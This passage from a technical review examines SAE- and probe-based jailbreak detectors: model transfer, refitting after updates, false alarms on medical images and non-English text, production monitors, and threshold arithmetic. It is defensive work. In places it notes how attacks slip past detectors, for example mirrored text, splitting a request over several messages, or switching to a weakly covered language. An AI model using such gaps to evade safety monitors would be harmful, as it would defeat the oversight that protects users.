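The measured benefit also depends on which classifier grades the answers. On a set of ready-made jailbreaks, the average success rate fell from 23.2% without the SAEs to 16.0% with them according to one classifier, and from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another. Developers comparing models should therefore use the same grader throughout.

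### Running one model's SAE on another

One SAE could serve several models if they represented concepts in the same way, but two models can have similar feature spaces and still be incompatible. Suppose model A represents harm along (1, 0) and topic along (0, 1), while model B does the reverse. The two spaces match perfectly once the axes are swapped, but a harm detector from A would measure topic on B. Suresh and colleagues argue that the space spanned by SAE features is consistent across setups, citing *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), but that consistency would not by itself let a detector transfer between models.

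To move an SAE, one first has to learn how the two spaces correspond. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, do this with affine maps, which multiply an activation by a matrix and add a constant. Suppose x ≈ By + c converts model B's activation y into model A's activation x, and y ≈ Ax + a converts it back. Model A's SAE can then process model B's activations:

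z = ReLU(W(By + c) + b)

ŷ = ADz + a

Errors in the maps add to the SAE's own errors, so an anomaly score would need at least a new threshold. Chen and colleagues find that small and large models have very similar representation spaces. They propose training a new SAE starting from the transferred one, which can cut training compute by up to half. That is a good reason to transfer an SAE, but the developer would still have to test the new one.

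### Keeping a detector after fine-tuning

A base model and its chat version are much more alike than two unrelated models. Kissane and colleagues tested SAEs on such pairs in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024). They found that the Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B chat models predicted text about as well with reconstructions from the base model's SAE as with those from their own.

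The base SAE isn't a close enough substitute for the chat SAE in an anomaly detector. On the Mistral chat model, the base SAE used 126 features per token (L0) and explained 60.9% of the variance, while the chat SAE used 101 and explained 69.2%. Switching to the base SAE therefore raises L0 by 25% and the unexplained variance by 27%, so both signals in the energy score go up even though the prompts are the same.

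These figures also exclude extremely large activations, such as those at the start-of-text token. They make up less than 1% of the total, but the transferred SAEs failed to reconstruct them. A detector that averages reconstruction error over a whole prompt should exclude such tokens, or they may dominate the average. On the first version of Gemma 2B, transfer failed even for ordinary activations.

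In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues offer an explanation relevant to updates. They find that base SAEs reconstruct chat activations about as well as base activations, but individual features activate in different contexts or at different strengths. They think fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features.

If so, a developer could check the reconstruction error after an update, find it normal and still have a broken detector. In the FreqMask-KM example, an ordinary input with features (5, 1, 0) has a score of 1. Suppose fine-tuning raises the first feature to 6.5 on that input. The SAE may reconstruct the new activation perfectly, but the score is now 2.5, the same as for the unusual input.

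Looking only for new features could also mislead the developer. Researchers compare model versions with crosscoders, a variant of the SAE that learns one set of features for both versions. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this method can make features shared by both versions seem to exist only in the fine-tuned one.

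These studies concern fine-tuning, and their results may not apply to quantization, which changes every activation slightly. A developer can easily measure the effect of quantization by running the same prompts through the unquantized and quantized models and comparing the scores for each prompt.

### From 8 billion parameters to frontier models

Suresh and colleagues tested models with 25 million to 8 billion parameters. They acknowledge that they can't read the activations of frontier models, but argue that consistent results across scales suggest their findings will hold for larger models.

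The paper's evidence for this is thin. It reports energy scores for only two models, which differed in much more than size, including the SAE and its training text. If the scores separated the stories less well on Llama because it had already seen many typos, as the paper suggests, typos should be even harder to detect in frontier models. The tests on two closed OpenAI models measured only exam accuracy, which doesn't show whether a model activated extra features.

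They could have tested a larger open model. The Goodfire release that included their 8B SAE also has one for Llama 3.3 70B, which Saiyed and colleagues used.

The ETH results don't show a steady trend with model size either. FreqMask-KM does worst on the smallest model, best on an 8B model, and worse again at 20B and 26B. Since the models come from different families, the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of architecture and training. A cleaner test would refit one recipe across a single family, which the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs already make possible.

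The ETH team also has a theoretical argument that bears on scale. FreqMask-KM has to find the k most frequent features from a limited sample. It will find the right ones with high probability if the number of safe examples satisfies

n ≥ (8 / γ²) log(4d / δ)

Here d is the number of features, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and γ is the difference in frequency between the last feature kept and the first one left out. With γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, an SAE with 16,384 features needs about 45,000 examples. An SAE 64 times as large needs only about 58,000, so dictionary size alone isn't an obstacle. A small γ is a bigger problem, since reducing it to 0.01 multiplies both example counts by 25.

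But this result is only about how accurately the detector learns what is normal. The team notes that local sparsity alone can't show whether unsafe inputs look different from safe ones. That depends on the model, and for a closed model only the company that runs it can check. A customer can ask for detection results on the exact version in use, but shouldn't infer them from results on an open model.

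### Refitting and retesting every version

A developer should treat each fine-tuned, quantized or updated model as a new model. They should also retest after changing the system prompt or chat template, because this changes the activations even when the weights stay the same.

The first step is to run a fixed set of harmless prompts and attacks through the old and new versions of the model, using the old detector on both. If the detector used to flag 100 of 10,000 harmless prompts and now flags 150, the change is too large to be chance. The share of attacks caught can fall even when the false positive rate is stable, so the developer has to check both. For a detector like FreqMask-KM, which reads the end of the answer, the developer also has to check which attacks succeed on the new version, because an attack that the model now refuses no longer belongs among the unsafe examples.

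The next step is to refit the SAE, cluster centers, kept features and threshold on the new version's activations. With saved activations, the ETH team trained each SAE in under five minutes on a single GPU and fitted FreqMask-KM in about ten minutes. Collecting the activations and labeling the answers probably takes longer.

The developer should then choose the layer and other settings again, using one group of attack datasets, and test the final detector on another. The Mahalanobis distance and a raw probe should go through the same process each time, since the method that worked best on the old version may not do so on the new one. Until the new results are available, the developer can keep the old version in service or rely on a text classifier.

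## Harmless inputs that look unusual

Even when an anomaly detector is refitted to match its current model, its score measures only how far an input is from the safe examples. Many harmless inputs are far from them too. JailDAM, a detector for models that take both images and text, has this problem. Its AUROC was 0.913 in a test with familiar harmless inputs, but fell to 0.706 when researchers added harmless medical images and text-only instructions, mainly because the medical images looked as unusual as the attacks.

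### Medical images that score like attacks

JailDAM represents each input using CLIP, a general-purpose model that turns images and text into vectors. An autoencoder trained only on harmless examples then reconstructs features computed from those vectors, and a high reconstruction error counts as a sign of attack.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) ran two tests on an autoencoder trained on examples from MM-Vet, a set of questions about general images. The original test compared the rest of MM-Vet with attacks from MM-SafetyBench. The harder test added medical-image questions from VQA-RAD and text instructions from Alpaca.

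| | Original test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.706 |
| Share of attacks caught (recall) | 97.6% | 94.5% |
| Share of alarms that were attacks (precision) | 94.9% | 56.9% |

False alarms rose from about 5 to 76 for every 100 attacks caught. Part of that rise comes from having more harmless inputs in the test, but AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of harmless inputs to attacks. The share of attacks caught should not have changed if the attacks and the threshold were the same, so the researchers probably chose a new threshold for the harder test.

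The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for medical images. The errors for attacks and medical images overlap almost completely, so any threshold that flags most of the attacks also flags most of the medical images.

The original setup was also too easy. A plain Mahalanobis distance, fitted to the activations of the open model LLaVA on harmless inputs, had an AUROC of 0.994 across three sets of attacks, compared with 0.955 for JailDAM. But the harmless test inputs came from the same collection as the training inputs, so this result doesn't show that the Mahalanobis method can handle medical images either.

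### What carries over to sparse autoencoders

JailDAM uses an ordinary autoencoder that doesn't read the activations of the model it protects. The experiment therefore can't show how large the problem would be for an SAE on a language model, and it provides no evidence about L0 or the weighting of rare features.

The reason for the failure also applies to SAE reconstruction error, since SAEs too reconstruct rare patterns less well. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that they reconstruct specialist detail less well, and trains SAEs on medical text instead of broad text. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) trains a second SAE to capture a pretrained SAE's reconstruction error in a specialist field.

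The effect is probably weaker for most SAEs than for JailDAM, whose autoencoder was trained on only about 414 examples. When an SAE is trained on hundreds of millions of tokens, some of them come from medical text. A hospital could reduce the remaining error with either of these methods, but that would also reduce the error on harmful medical requests, which use the same vocabulary.

### Comparing each input with known attacks

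The remedy in the JailDAM re-examination is to measure how close an input is to known attacks as well as to harmless examples. Ideally, a detector would use the ratio

log [p(x | attack) / p(x | harmless)]

The evidence that an input is an attack depends on the ratio of its probability among attacks to its probability among harmless inputs. An anomaly detector estimates only the second probability. A medical image is rare among general harmless inputs, but it is also rare among attacks, so the ratio may not be high.

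The researchers approximate this ratio with a difference of distances. They take the activation at the last token of the input and reduce it to 256 numbers with a small network trained to separate harmful from harmless examples. Their MCD method then computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest harmless dataset and subtracts the distance to the nearest harmful one. KCD does the same with the distance to the 50th-nearest example of each kind.

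Suppose harmless examples center on (0, 0) and attacks on (4, 0). With ordinary distances:

| Input | Distance to harmless center | Distance to attack center | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at (4, 1) | 4.12 | 1.00 | 3.12 |
| Medical image at (0, 5) | 5.00 | 6.40 | −1.40 |
| Medical image at (3, 5) | 5.83 | 5.10 | 0.73 |

An anomaly detector would rank both medical images above the attack, but ranking by the difference puts both below it. With a cut-off of 0, the second image would still cause a false alarm. An input far from both groups can be flagged even if it is only slightly closer to the attacks.

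The researchers then built a larger benchmark with new sources of harmless inputs and some new attacks. They also made a version of JailDAM with a second autoencoder trained on attacks, which scores inputs by the difference between the two errors. For MCD and KCD, the table shows the layer with the highest AUROC:

| Method | Protected model | AUROC | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
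| JailDAM | Any | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with two autoencoders | Any | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| KCD | LLaVA | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| MCD | LLaVA | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| KCD | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| MCD | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |

The contrastive methods clearly rank inputs better, but these false positive rates are too high for most products. The researchers suggest raising the threshold until fewer than 1% of harmless inputs trigger an alarm. Under the bell-curve assumption, MCD on LLaVA would then catch about 78% of attacks.

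The benchmark contains no medical images, so it doesn't show whether the remedy fixes the failure that motivated it. The remedy also needs examples of attacks, so it loses the main advantage of anomaly detection, which is working without them.

### An autoencoder that reads harm scores

*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* seems to contradict the JailDAM result. Its detector, LoD, also uses an autoencoder trained only on harmless inputs, yet its AUROC averaged between 0.97 and 0.98 across six unseen attacks for each of three models.

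The explanation is probably that the autoencoder takes harm probabilities as input rather than raw activations. LoD first trains a linear classifier at every layer to separate harmless prompts from plainly harmful ones, and the autoencoder then reconstructs the classifiers' probabilities of harm. An unfamiliar topic doesn't raise the reconstruction error unless it also produces an unfamiliar pattern of probabilities. Giving the autoencoder raw activations reduced performance more than any other ablation the researchers tried. Training LoD requires labeled examples of harm but no jailbreaks.

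The harmless inputs in the main test came from a different dataset than the training inputs, which is already a mild shift. The researchers also tested questions about art, computer science and mathematics. Average anomaly scores were between 0.03 and 0.13 for these subjects and between 0.22 and 0.90 for the attacks. The researchers don't report false positive rates for the three subjects, but under the bell-curve assumption, their thresholds would flag at most about 5% of the questions in each.

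This is encouraging, but all three are academic subjects. The paper reports no separate results for medical images, other languages or poor-quality photographs, so LoD could still fail on the kind of input that JailDAM got wrong.

LoD also had trouble with the MML attack, which hides a harmful request in mirrored text and a scrambled list of words. LoD's AUROC on this attack was between 0.88 and 0.96, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught none of the attacks on any of the three models. A few harmless prompts scored so high that the threshold needed for a 1% false positive rate was above the score of every MML attack. One harmless prompt that scored higher than an MML attack asked for Python code to draw a figure like the one in the image.

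### Harmful requests that look ordinary

Whether an input is unusual and whether it is harmful are separate questions:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | A request for a bread recipe | A thief asking how to open a locked car without the key |
| Unusual | A question about a medical image | A harmful request followed by an optimized string of nonsense |

An anomaly score separates unusual inputs from usual ones, but a safety team needs to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. The score works when nearly all the harmful inputs are unusual and nearly all the harmless ones are usual, as in JailDAM's original test.

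The thief's question goes undetected because nothing about it is rare. An SAE trained on general text is likely to have features for cars, locks and requests for instructions, and it can reconstruct the activation with a normal number of them at normal strengths. A driver who has lost a key could send the same words and produce identical activations, so no detector that uses only the prompt could tell the two people apart.

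Other harmful requests do differ from harmless ones, but nothing makes an anomaly score weight that difference more heavily than a change of topic or style, such as the typos and Shakespeare passages in the GPT-2 experiment.

An attacker can also divide a harmful request into several messages that each look ordinary. In tests, neither MCD nor KCD could detect conversations that start innocently and gradually become harmful unless it had training examples from the same dataset. Five to ten examples greatly improved detection, so labeled examples of this kind of attack may help more than a better anomaly score.

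### When flagging the unusual is the goal

A cooking assistant may need to turn away a harmless question about taxes. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, used SAEs for Gemma 2 to filter out such requests. The ICML 2026 version, *Domain Restriction via SAE Multi-Layer Transitions*, describes the aim as deciding whether to handle, reject or reroute a request.

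The filter works as follows:

1. At each layer, average the feature strengths over the text, drop features that are active on too many kinds of text, and keep the ten strongest.
2. In a set of on-topic texts, count how often each feature at one layer occurs together with each feature at the next.
3. Give a new text a high score if its pairs of features were rare in that set.

In a test on news articles, with one of four topics counted as in scope, the AUROC on Gemma 2 2B ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. Some errors were reasonable, such as when a filter trained on business news accepted technology articles about company earnings.

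The filter did much worse on CLINC150, where 150 narrow kinds of request count as on-topic. The AUROC was 0.74, and a threshold that rejected 95% of the off-topic requests would also have rejected 83% of the on-topic ones. Shaheen and Mendelson think the SAE features are too coarse to tell so many kinds of request apart.

Treating unusual inputs as off-topic does no harm in a topic filter, because the filter is supposed to find off-topic inputs. But a topic filter can't replace a safety check, because a bank's assistant could accept a question about hiding money from the tax office as on-topic.

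### Features that change meaning with the language

Other languages are a common source of harmless but unfamiliar inputs, and they can affect alarms on named features as well as anomaly scores. The Gemma 2 2B feature mentioned earlier, which is associated with refusal in English and compliance in Japanese, is a small, informal example. The finding comes from 200 benchmark entries that GPT-4o mini translated, and no human checked the translations. GPT-4o mini also judged whether Gemma had refused, using only the first 30 tokens of each answer, so it may have missed Japanese refusals that began with a long polite phrase.

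Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, made a larger comparison of three chat models in eight languages. For each language and layer, they found the five SAE features most strongly associated with harmful answers and the five most strongly associated with harmless ones. They measured the overlap between two languages' lists as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in both lists combined. For example, two lists of five that share one feature have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11.

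In the late layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the overlap between the Arabic and Russian harm features was 0.515, or more than three shared features out of five. English overlapped least with the other languages. In the last ten layers of Llama 3.1 8B, its overlap with any other language was at most 0.033, about the same as sharing one feature in three of those layers and none in the others. The directions of the English features were also unlike those of the others, so the low overlap wasn't just due to different SAE features representing nearly the same direction.

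An alarm based on features chosen from English prompts could therefore miss harmful requests in Arabic. But five features are a small sample, and an SAE probe that uses many features may transfer better. A probe on raw activations might too, since Upadhyaya and Sikdar cite earlier work in which a refusal direction computed from English also worked in other languages.

Harm features may also cause false alarms. In Llama and Qwen, the features for harmful answers in Hindi pointed in similar directions to the features for Hindi itself. When the researchers switched off these harm features, both models wrote less of their output in Hindi. Gemma 2 9B, where the directions were much less similar, kept writing in Hindi. A harm feature that partly represents Hindi might be active on harmless Hindi prompts, though the researchers didn't measure false alarms.

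### False positives for each kind of input

Suppose 95% of harmless prompts are in English and 5% are in Hindi, and the diagnostic flags 0.4% of the harmless English prompts and 12% of the harmless Hindi ones. The overall false-positive rate is 0.98%, which meets a target of 1%, but a harmless prompt in Hindi is 30 times as likely to be flagged as one in English.

A developer should therefore measure false positives separately for each of the following that the product will meet in service:

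- languages, including dialects and mixed-language prompts
- specialist fields, such as medicine, law and chemistry
- formats, such as code, tables, scanned pages and long documents
- levels of input quality, such as typing errors, faulty speech transcripts and blurred photos

Each group needs its own sample of harmless inputs. If none of 300 inputs causes an alarm, the group's false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. Common combinations, such as medical questions in Hindi, also need their own samples, because a detector can work well on medical questions and on Hindi text but still fail on the combination.

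To find the cause of a high rate, the developer can change one thing at a time, such as by translating the same prompts or blurring the same photos. A fluent speaker should check the translations, because awkward wording can look unusual in any language.

If one group has too many false alarms, the developer can add harmless examples from that group to the data that define normal and refit the detector, or raise the threshold for that group. Both changes can let more attacks through, and an attacker can switch to the language with the weakest protection, so the developer has to measure the share of attacks caught in each group. If harmless inputs and attacks have nearly the same scores, as JailDAM's medical images and attacks did, no threshold will help, and that group needs a classifier trained on labeled examples.

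## A production detector and the arithmetic of a decision to deploy

At least one company, the Japanese technology firm Rakuten, uses probes on SAE features in a live product, where they screen messages to its AI agents for personal data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, published in 2025, calls this the first known enterprise use of SAEs in a language-model guardrail. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and built the detector with Rakuten, so this is a vendor's account of its own work. Detecting personal data is also probably easier than detecting jailbreaks, because someone who types a phone number usually isn't trying to hide it.

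### Personal data in messages to Rakuten's agents

The detector labels each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number or an email address, or as none of these, so that Rakuten can remove personal details before processing the message further. Goodfire cares most about recall, the share of personal details that the detector catches, because a missed detail is worse than a false alarm.

The probes read a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processes each message in parallel with the main model that answers the user. An SAE with 32,768 features encodes Llama's layer 12 activations. This "sidecar" works even if the main model is closed, and updates to the main model don't affect it. But a jailbreak detector built this way could show only how Llama processed an attack, not whether the attack worked on the main model.

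Goodfire couldn't train its probes on customers' messages, so it had language models write the training examples. It tested the probes on similar synthetic text and on real English and Japanese messages to Rakuten, which vary more in format and length. The SAE probes had higher recall than probes on raw activations, and their performance dropped much less on the real messages. Goodfire shows the recall figures only in plots.

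Most earlier comparisons favored raw probes, and Goodfire was surprised by its own result. It suggests several possible reasons:

- The shift from synthetic to real text may be larger than the shifts in other studies.
- The SAE has only eight times as many features as the activation has entries, while most earlier studies used 32 times as many.
- The probes classify single tokens, not whole prompts.
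- Much of the text is Japanese, which Llama 3.1 handles less well than English.

The last reason fits another of Goodfire's results, in which the SAE probes had no advantage on English-only data.

Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the same task. It matched the SAE probes when the exact boundaries of each personal detail had to be marked, and beat them when marking half of the detail was enough. Goodfire's case for the probes is that adding another one to a sidecar adds almost no overhead, whereas extending DeBERTa to a new task means retraining it or running a second classifier.

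GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 found the personal data about as well as the SAE probe but cost 10 and 500 times as much. (Goodfire's marketing page, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, gives the range as 15 to 500.) Most of the probe's saving comes from using a small model, so a raw probe would be just as cheap. Asking Llama 3.1 8B itself to find the data gave an F1 score of 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe on the same model.

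### What deployed jailbreak monitors read

The jailbreak monitors that companies have described in most detail use raw activations, not SAE features. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for stopping Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as Claude writes its answer, averaging over neighboring tokens so that a single odd token can't cause an alarm. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the text, and the system combines the two scores.

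Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, where its output didn't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run one large classifier on all traffic. Combining the probe and the text classifier worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

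Google also reads raw activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini products. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts but 99.1% in long ones, where harmless tokens diluted the signal. The probe they selected uses the highest score from any ten-token window and missed 3.0% of attacks in long prompts. An SAE probe that averages features over a whole prompt could fail in the same way as the linear probe.

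OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, with GPT-5.6, the company added "activation classifiers" to detect cyber abuse. It defines these as detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, which could mean either raw activations or SAE features. For internal monitoring, OpenAI runs such classifiers on every token a model generates and passes possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute. NeuralTrust, a security company, describes a similar two-stage system in Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Claude Opus 5.

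### How many alarms would be real

Imagine a service that receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 0.1% are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 2.3% of harmless requests, the rate that Suresh and colleagues measured at two standard deviations above the mean. Each day it produces

1,000 × 0.90 = 900 true alarms

999,000 × 0.023 = 22,977 false alarms

Only 900 of the 23,877 alarms, or 3.8%, are real. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each, checking them all takes about 800 hours a day.

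In general, if π is the share of requests that are attacks, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

This equals one half when the two terms in the denominator are equal, so the required false positive rate is

f = πt / (1 − π) = 0.0009 / 0.999 ≈ 0.09%

That is about 25 times lower than 2.3%, and the detector would still have to catch 90% of attacks. Raising the threshold alone won't achieve this. Under the bell-curve assumption, the original detector has an AUROC of about 0.99, higher than that of most of the SAE detectors above. Raising its threshold until half the alarms are real would reduce the false positive rate to about 0.05%, but the detector would then catch only 49% of attacks.

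The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and, except in the last column, the false positive rate at 2.3%:

| Requests that are attacks | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real | False positive rate at which half would be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 72,000 | 21,160 | 77.3% | 7.8% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 22,770 | 28.3% | 0.91% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 22,977 | 3.8% | 0.090% |
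| 0.01% | 90 | 22,998 | 0.4% | 0.009% |

Developers rarely know the attack rate before launch. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 8%, an estimate of the share of queries in public chat logs that are malicious. Attacks of a single dangerous kind are probably much rarer. Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so the weapons-related attacks it caught made up at most one request in 2,000. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible attack rates.

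The number of false alarms also depends on the mix of harmless traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, using a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. At an attack rate of 2%, only 7.6% of its alarms were real. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs chosen to be hard to tell from attacks, so a service with many of these harder runs would get far more false alarms.

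A second stage can make a 2.3% false positive rate workable. Suppose a slower classifier checks all 23,877 flagged requests and confirms 95% of the attacks but also 2% of the harmless requests. That leaves 855 true alarms and about 460 false ones, so 65% of the remaining alarms are real, and the system still catches 85.5% of all attacks. The developer must measure the 2% rate on requests that the first stage flagged, because these may be harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

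### Choosing a threshold

Setting a threshold means judging how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more attack. Kramár and colleagues make that judgment explicit by choosing the threshold that minimizes a weighted sum of error rates on validation data. The false positive rate on ordinary prompts has a weight of 50, and the share of attacks missed has a weight of 5.

Under these weights, one missed attack counts as much as about 100 false alarms, even though the false-positive rate has the larger weight. The weights apply to rates, and harmless requests are far more common than attacks. In the imagined service, one percentage point of missed attacks is 10 attacks, so each has a weight of 5/10 = 0.5. One percentage point of false positives is 9,990 requests, so each has a weight of 50/9,990 ≈ 0.005.

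The developer can use this ratio to compare the two thresholds above. The lower one misses 100 attacks a day and causes 22,977 false alarms, while the higher one misses about 510 attacks and causes about 500 false alarms. The lower threshold therefore catches about 410 more attacks but causes about 22,500 more false alarms, or about 55 for each additional attack caught. It is the better choice if missing an attack is more than 55 times as bad as a false alarm.

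It helps to test the chosen threshold on a different kind of traffic. Kramár and colleagues used harmless non-coding prompts for validation and coding prompts for the test, where their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts. At that rate, the imagined service would have about 7,000 false alarms a day.

### What an alarm triggers

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. Rakuten removes the flagged text. In Anthropic's system, an alarm from the probe only triggers a second check. OpenAI warns that its safeguards for Astra may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. If its monitor for unauthorized model actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before continuing, while a task sent through the API stops.

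Another possible response is to steer the model toward refusing. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* measured the side effects of doing this. The researchers found a feature in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini that makes the model refuse more when amplified, and held it at a strength of 10 or 12 on every prompt. The refusal rates below are for prompts from the WildGuard dataset, many written in the style of jailbreaks. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

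| | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt about safety | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The steered model was less accurate on the exams even though it didn't refuse any of the questions. Amplifying a feature for philosophy also reduced accuracy, so the damage doesn't seem specific to refusal. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off, with its MMLU accuracy falling from 68.0% to 59.1%.

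The researchers suggest steering only when necessary, for example when a prompt classifier is uncertain. In the imagined service, steering only the flagged requests would leave 97.7% of harmless ones unsteered. If the flagged requests behaved like the WildGuard prompts, steering at a strength of 10 would block about 290 more attacks a day than no steering, but the model would also refuse about 7,950 more harmless requests. The other 13,600 or so flagged harmless requests would get answers from a less capable model. A second check seems a better first response to a flag, since it doesn't affect the answer if the request turns out to be harmless.

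### How many harmless prompts to test

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on n independent harmless prompts. If its true false positive rate were f, the chance of this would be (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 0.1% and n = 3,000, the chance is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497

This is just under 5%, so if the detector raises no false alarms in 3,000 prompts, we can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below the 0.09% from the previous calculation, we would need about 3,320 prompts with no false alarms.

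A good detector can easily fail this test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, it has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms in 3,000 prompts. With 30,000 prompts, the developer can allow up to 20 false alarms and still conclude that the rate is below 0.1%. The same detector would pass this larger test about 92% of the time.

The calculation assumes independent prompts. If one customer sends 1,000 requests based on the same template, they may all pass or all cause alarms, so they provide little more evidence than a single request. The developer should remove near-duplicates and limit how many requests each customer contributes to the sample.

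The prompts must also come from the service's real traffic, because the bound applies only to the population they were drawn from. Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chats. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, so systems with the same refusal rate on WildChat differed by nearly a factor of two. Both rates were lower than on WildChat, but on another service they could be higher.

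Real traffic contains some attacks. At a rate of 0.1%, 30,000 requests would include about 30, so someone should read each flagged request before counting it as a false alarm.

### Tests in order of cost

Some tests take minutes on saved activations and others take weeks, so it makes sense to run the fastest first and stop at the first failure. The exact order depends on the service, especially on whether it already has labeled attacks.

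| Test | Data needed | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the SAE's error and L0 on its training text and on live traffic, since it may lack features for the traffic | Samples of both, without labels | Much higher values on the traffic, or on one language or prompt length, that remain after refitting |
| Compare the detector with a raw probe and the Mahalanobis distance, which often do as well or better | Labeled attacks and harmless traffic | The SAE detector catches no more attacks than the best simpler method at the same false positive rate |
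| Hold out each attack dataset in turn, since classifiers learn to recognize datasets | Several attack datasets, with harmless prompts from the same sources | Too few attacks caught in any category the service must block |
| Rerun the evaluation on the exact model version and chat template in service, since settings may not carry over | A fixed set of attacks and harmless prompts | Either error rate above its limit after refitting |
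| Count false alarms on real traffic | 30,000 independent requests and people to check the alarms | More than 20 false alarms, for a limit of 0.1% |
| Count false alarms by language, field and format, since harmless inputs can look unusual | A separate sample for each group | Any group above its limit |
| Retrain the SAE with other sizes and seeds, since its features may change | Training text and computing time for at least eight SAEs | Results that vary by more than the detector's lead over the raw probe |
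| Ask skilled testers to get past the detector | Weeks of testing against the full system | A method that works repeatedly on different harmful requests |
| Run a shadow deployment | About a month of live traffic | More alarms than the second stage or the reviewers can handle |

If the SAE detector fails the comparison with simpler methods, only that detector is ruled out, and the developer can put the raw probe through the remaining tests. The test with other sizes and seeds doesn't apply to the probe, and skipping it saves most of the computing time.

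If a detector catches 270 of 300 unseen attacks, its measured detection rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. That margin applies only to attacks like those in the sample. Future attackers may use different methods, so the test doesn't guarantee a 90% detection rate in service. Cunningham and colleagues therefore had people try to break Anthropic's system for about 1,700 hours, which turned up one serious weakness.

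### Monitoring after launch

The daily number of alarms is easy to track, but it doesn't show whether the detector is missing more attacks. If detection in the imagined service fell from 90% to 45%, the daily total of 23,877 alarms would drop by 450, or less than 2%, and normal variation between weekdays could hide the change.

Reading random unflagged requests won't reveal it either. At 90% detection, the 976,123 unflagged requests contain 100 attacks, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 10,000 requests on average to find one. Reviewers will probably find more attacks by reading requests that score just below the threshold or that a different detector flags.

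Between planned updates, the developer can also run a daily test with the fixed set of attacks it uses to compare model versions. A sudden fall in the scores points to an unplanned change in the model, chat template or detector. OpenAI runs similar regression tests to check that its safeguards still cover the jailbreaks it has already found.

Information about new attacks has to come from a different source. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid-response options for jailbreaks alongside real-time classifiers.

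Traffic can also change while the system stays the same. In the earlier example of English and Hindi prompts, doubling the Hindi share to 10% would raise the overall false positive rate from 0.98% to 1.56%. The developer should therefore track alarm rates, L0 and reconstruction error separately for each language and prompt length.

When traffic changes, the developer may need to refit an anomaly detector on recent requests. A second detector should check those requests first, so that the refitted detector doesn't learn to treat attacks as normal. Before replacing the old version, the developer should test the new one on the fixed attacks and a fresh sample of harmless traffic. The developer should also decide before launch at what error rate to return the detector to shadow mode, and which other safeguard will protect the service in the meantime.
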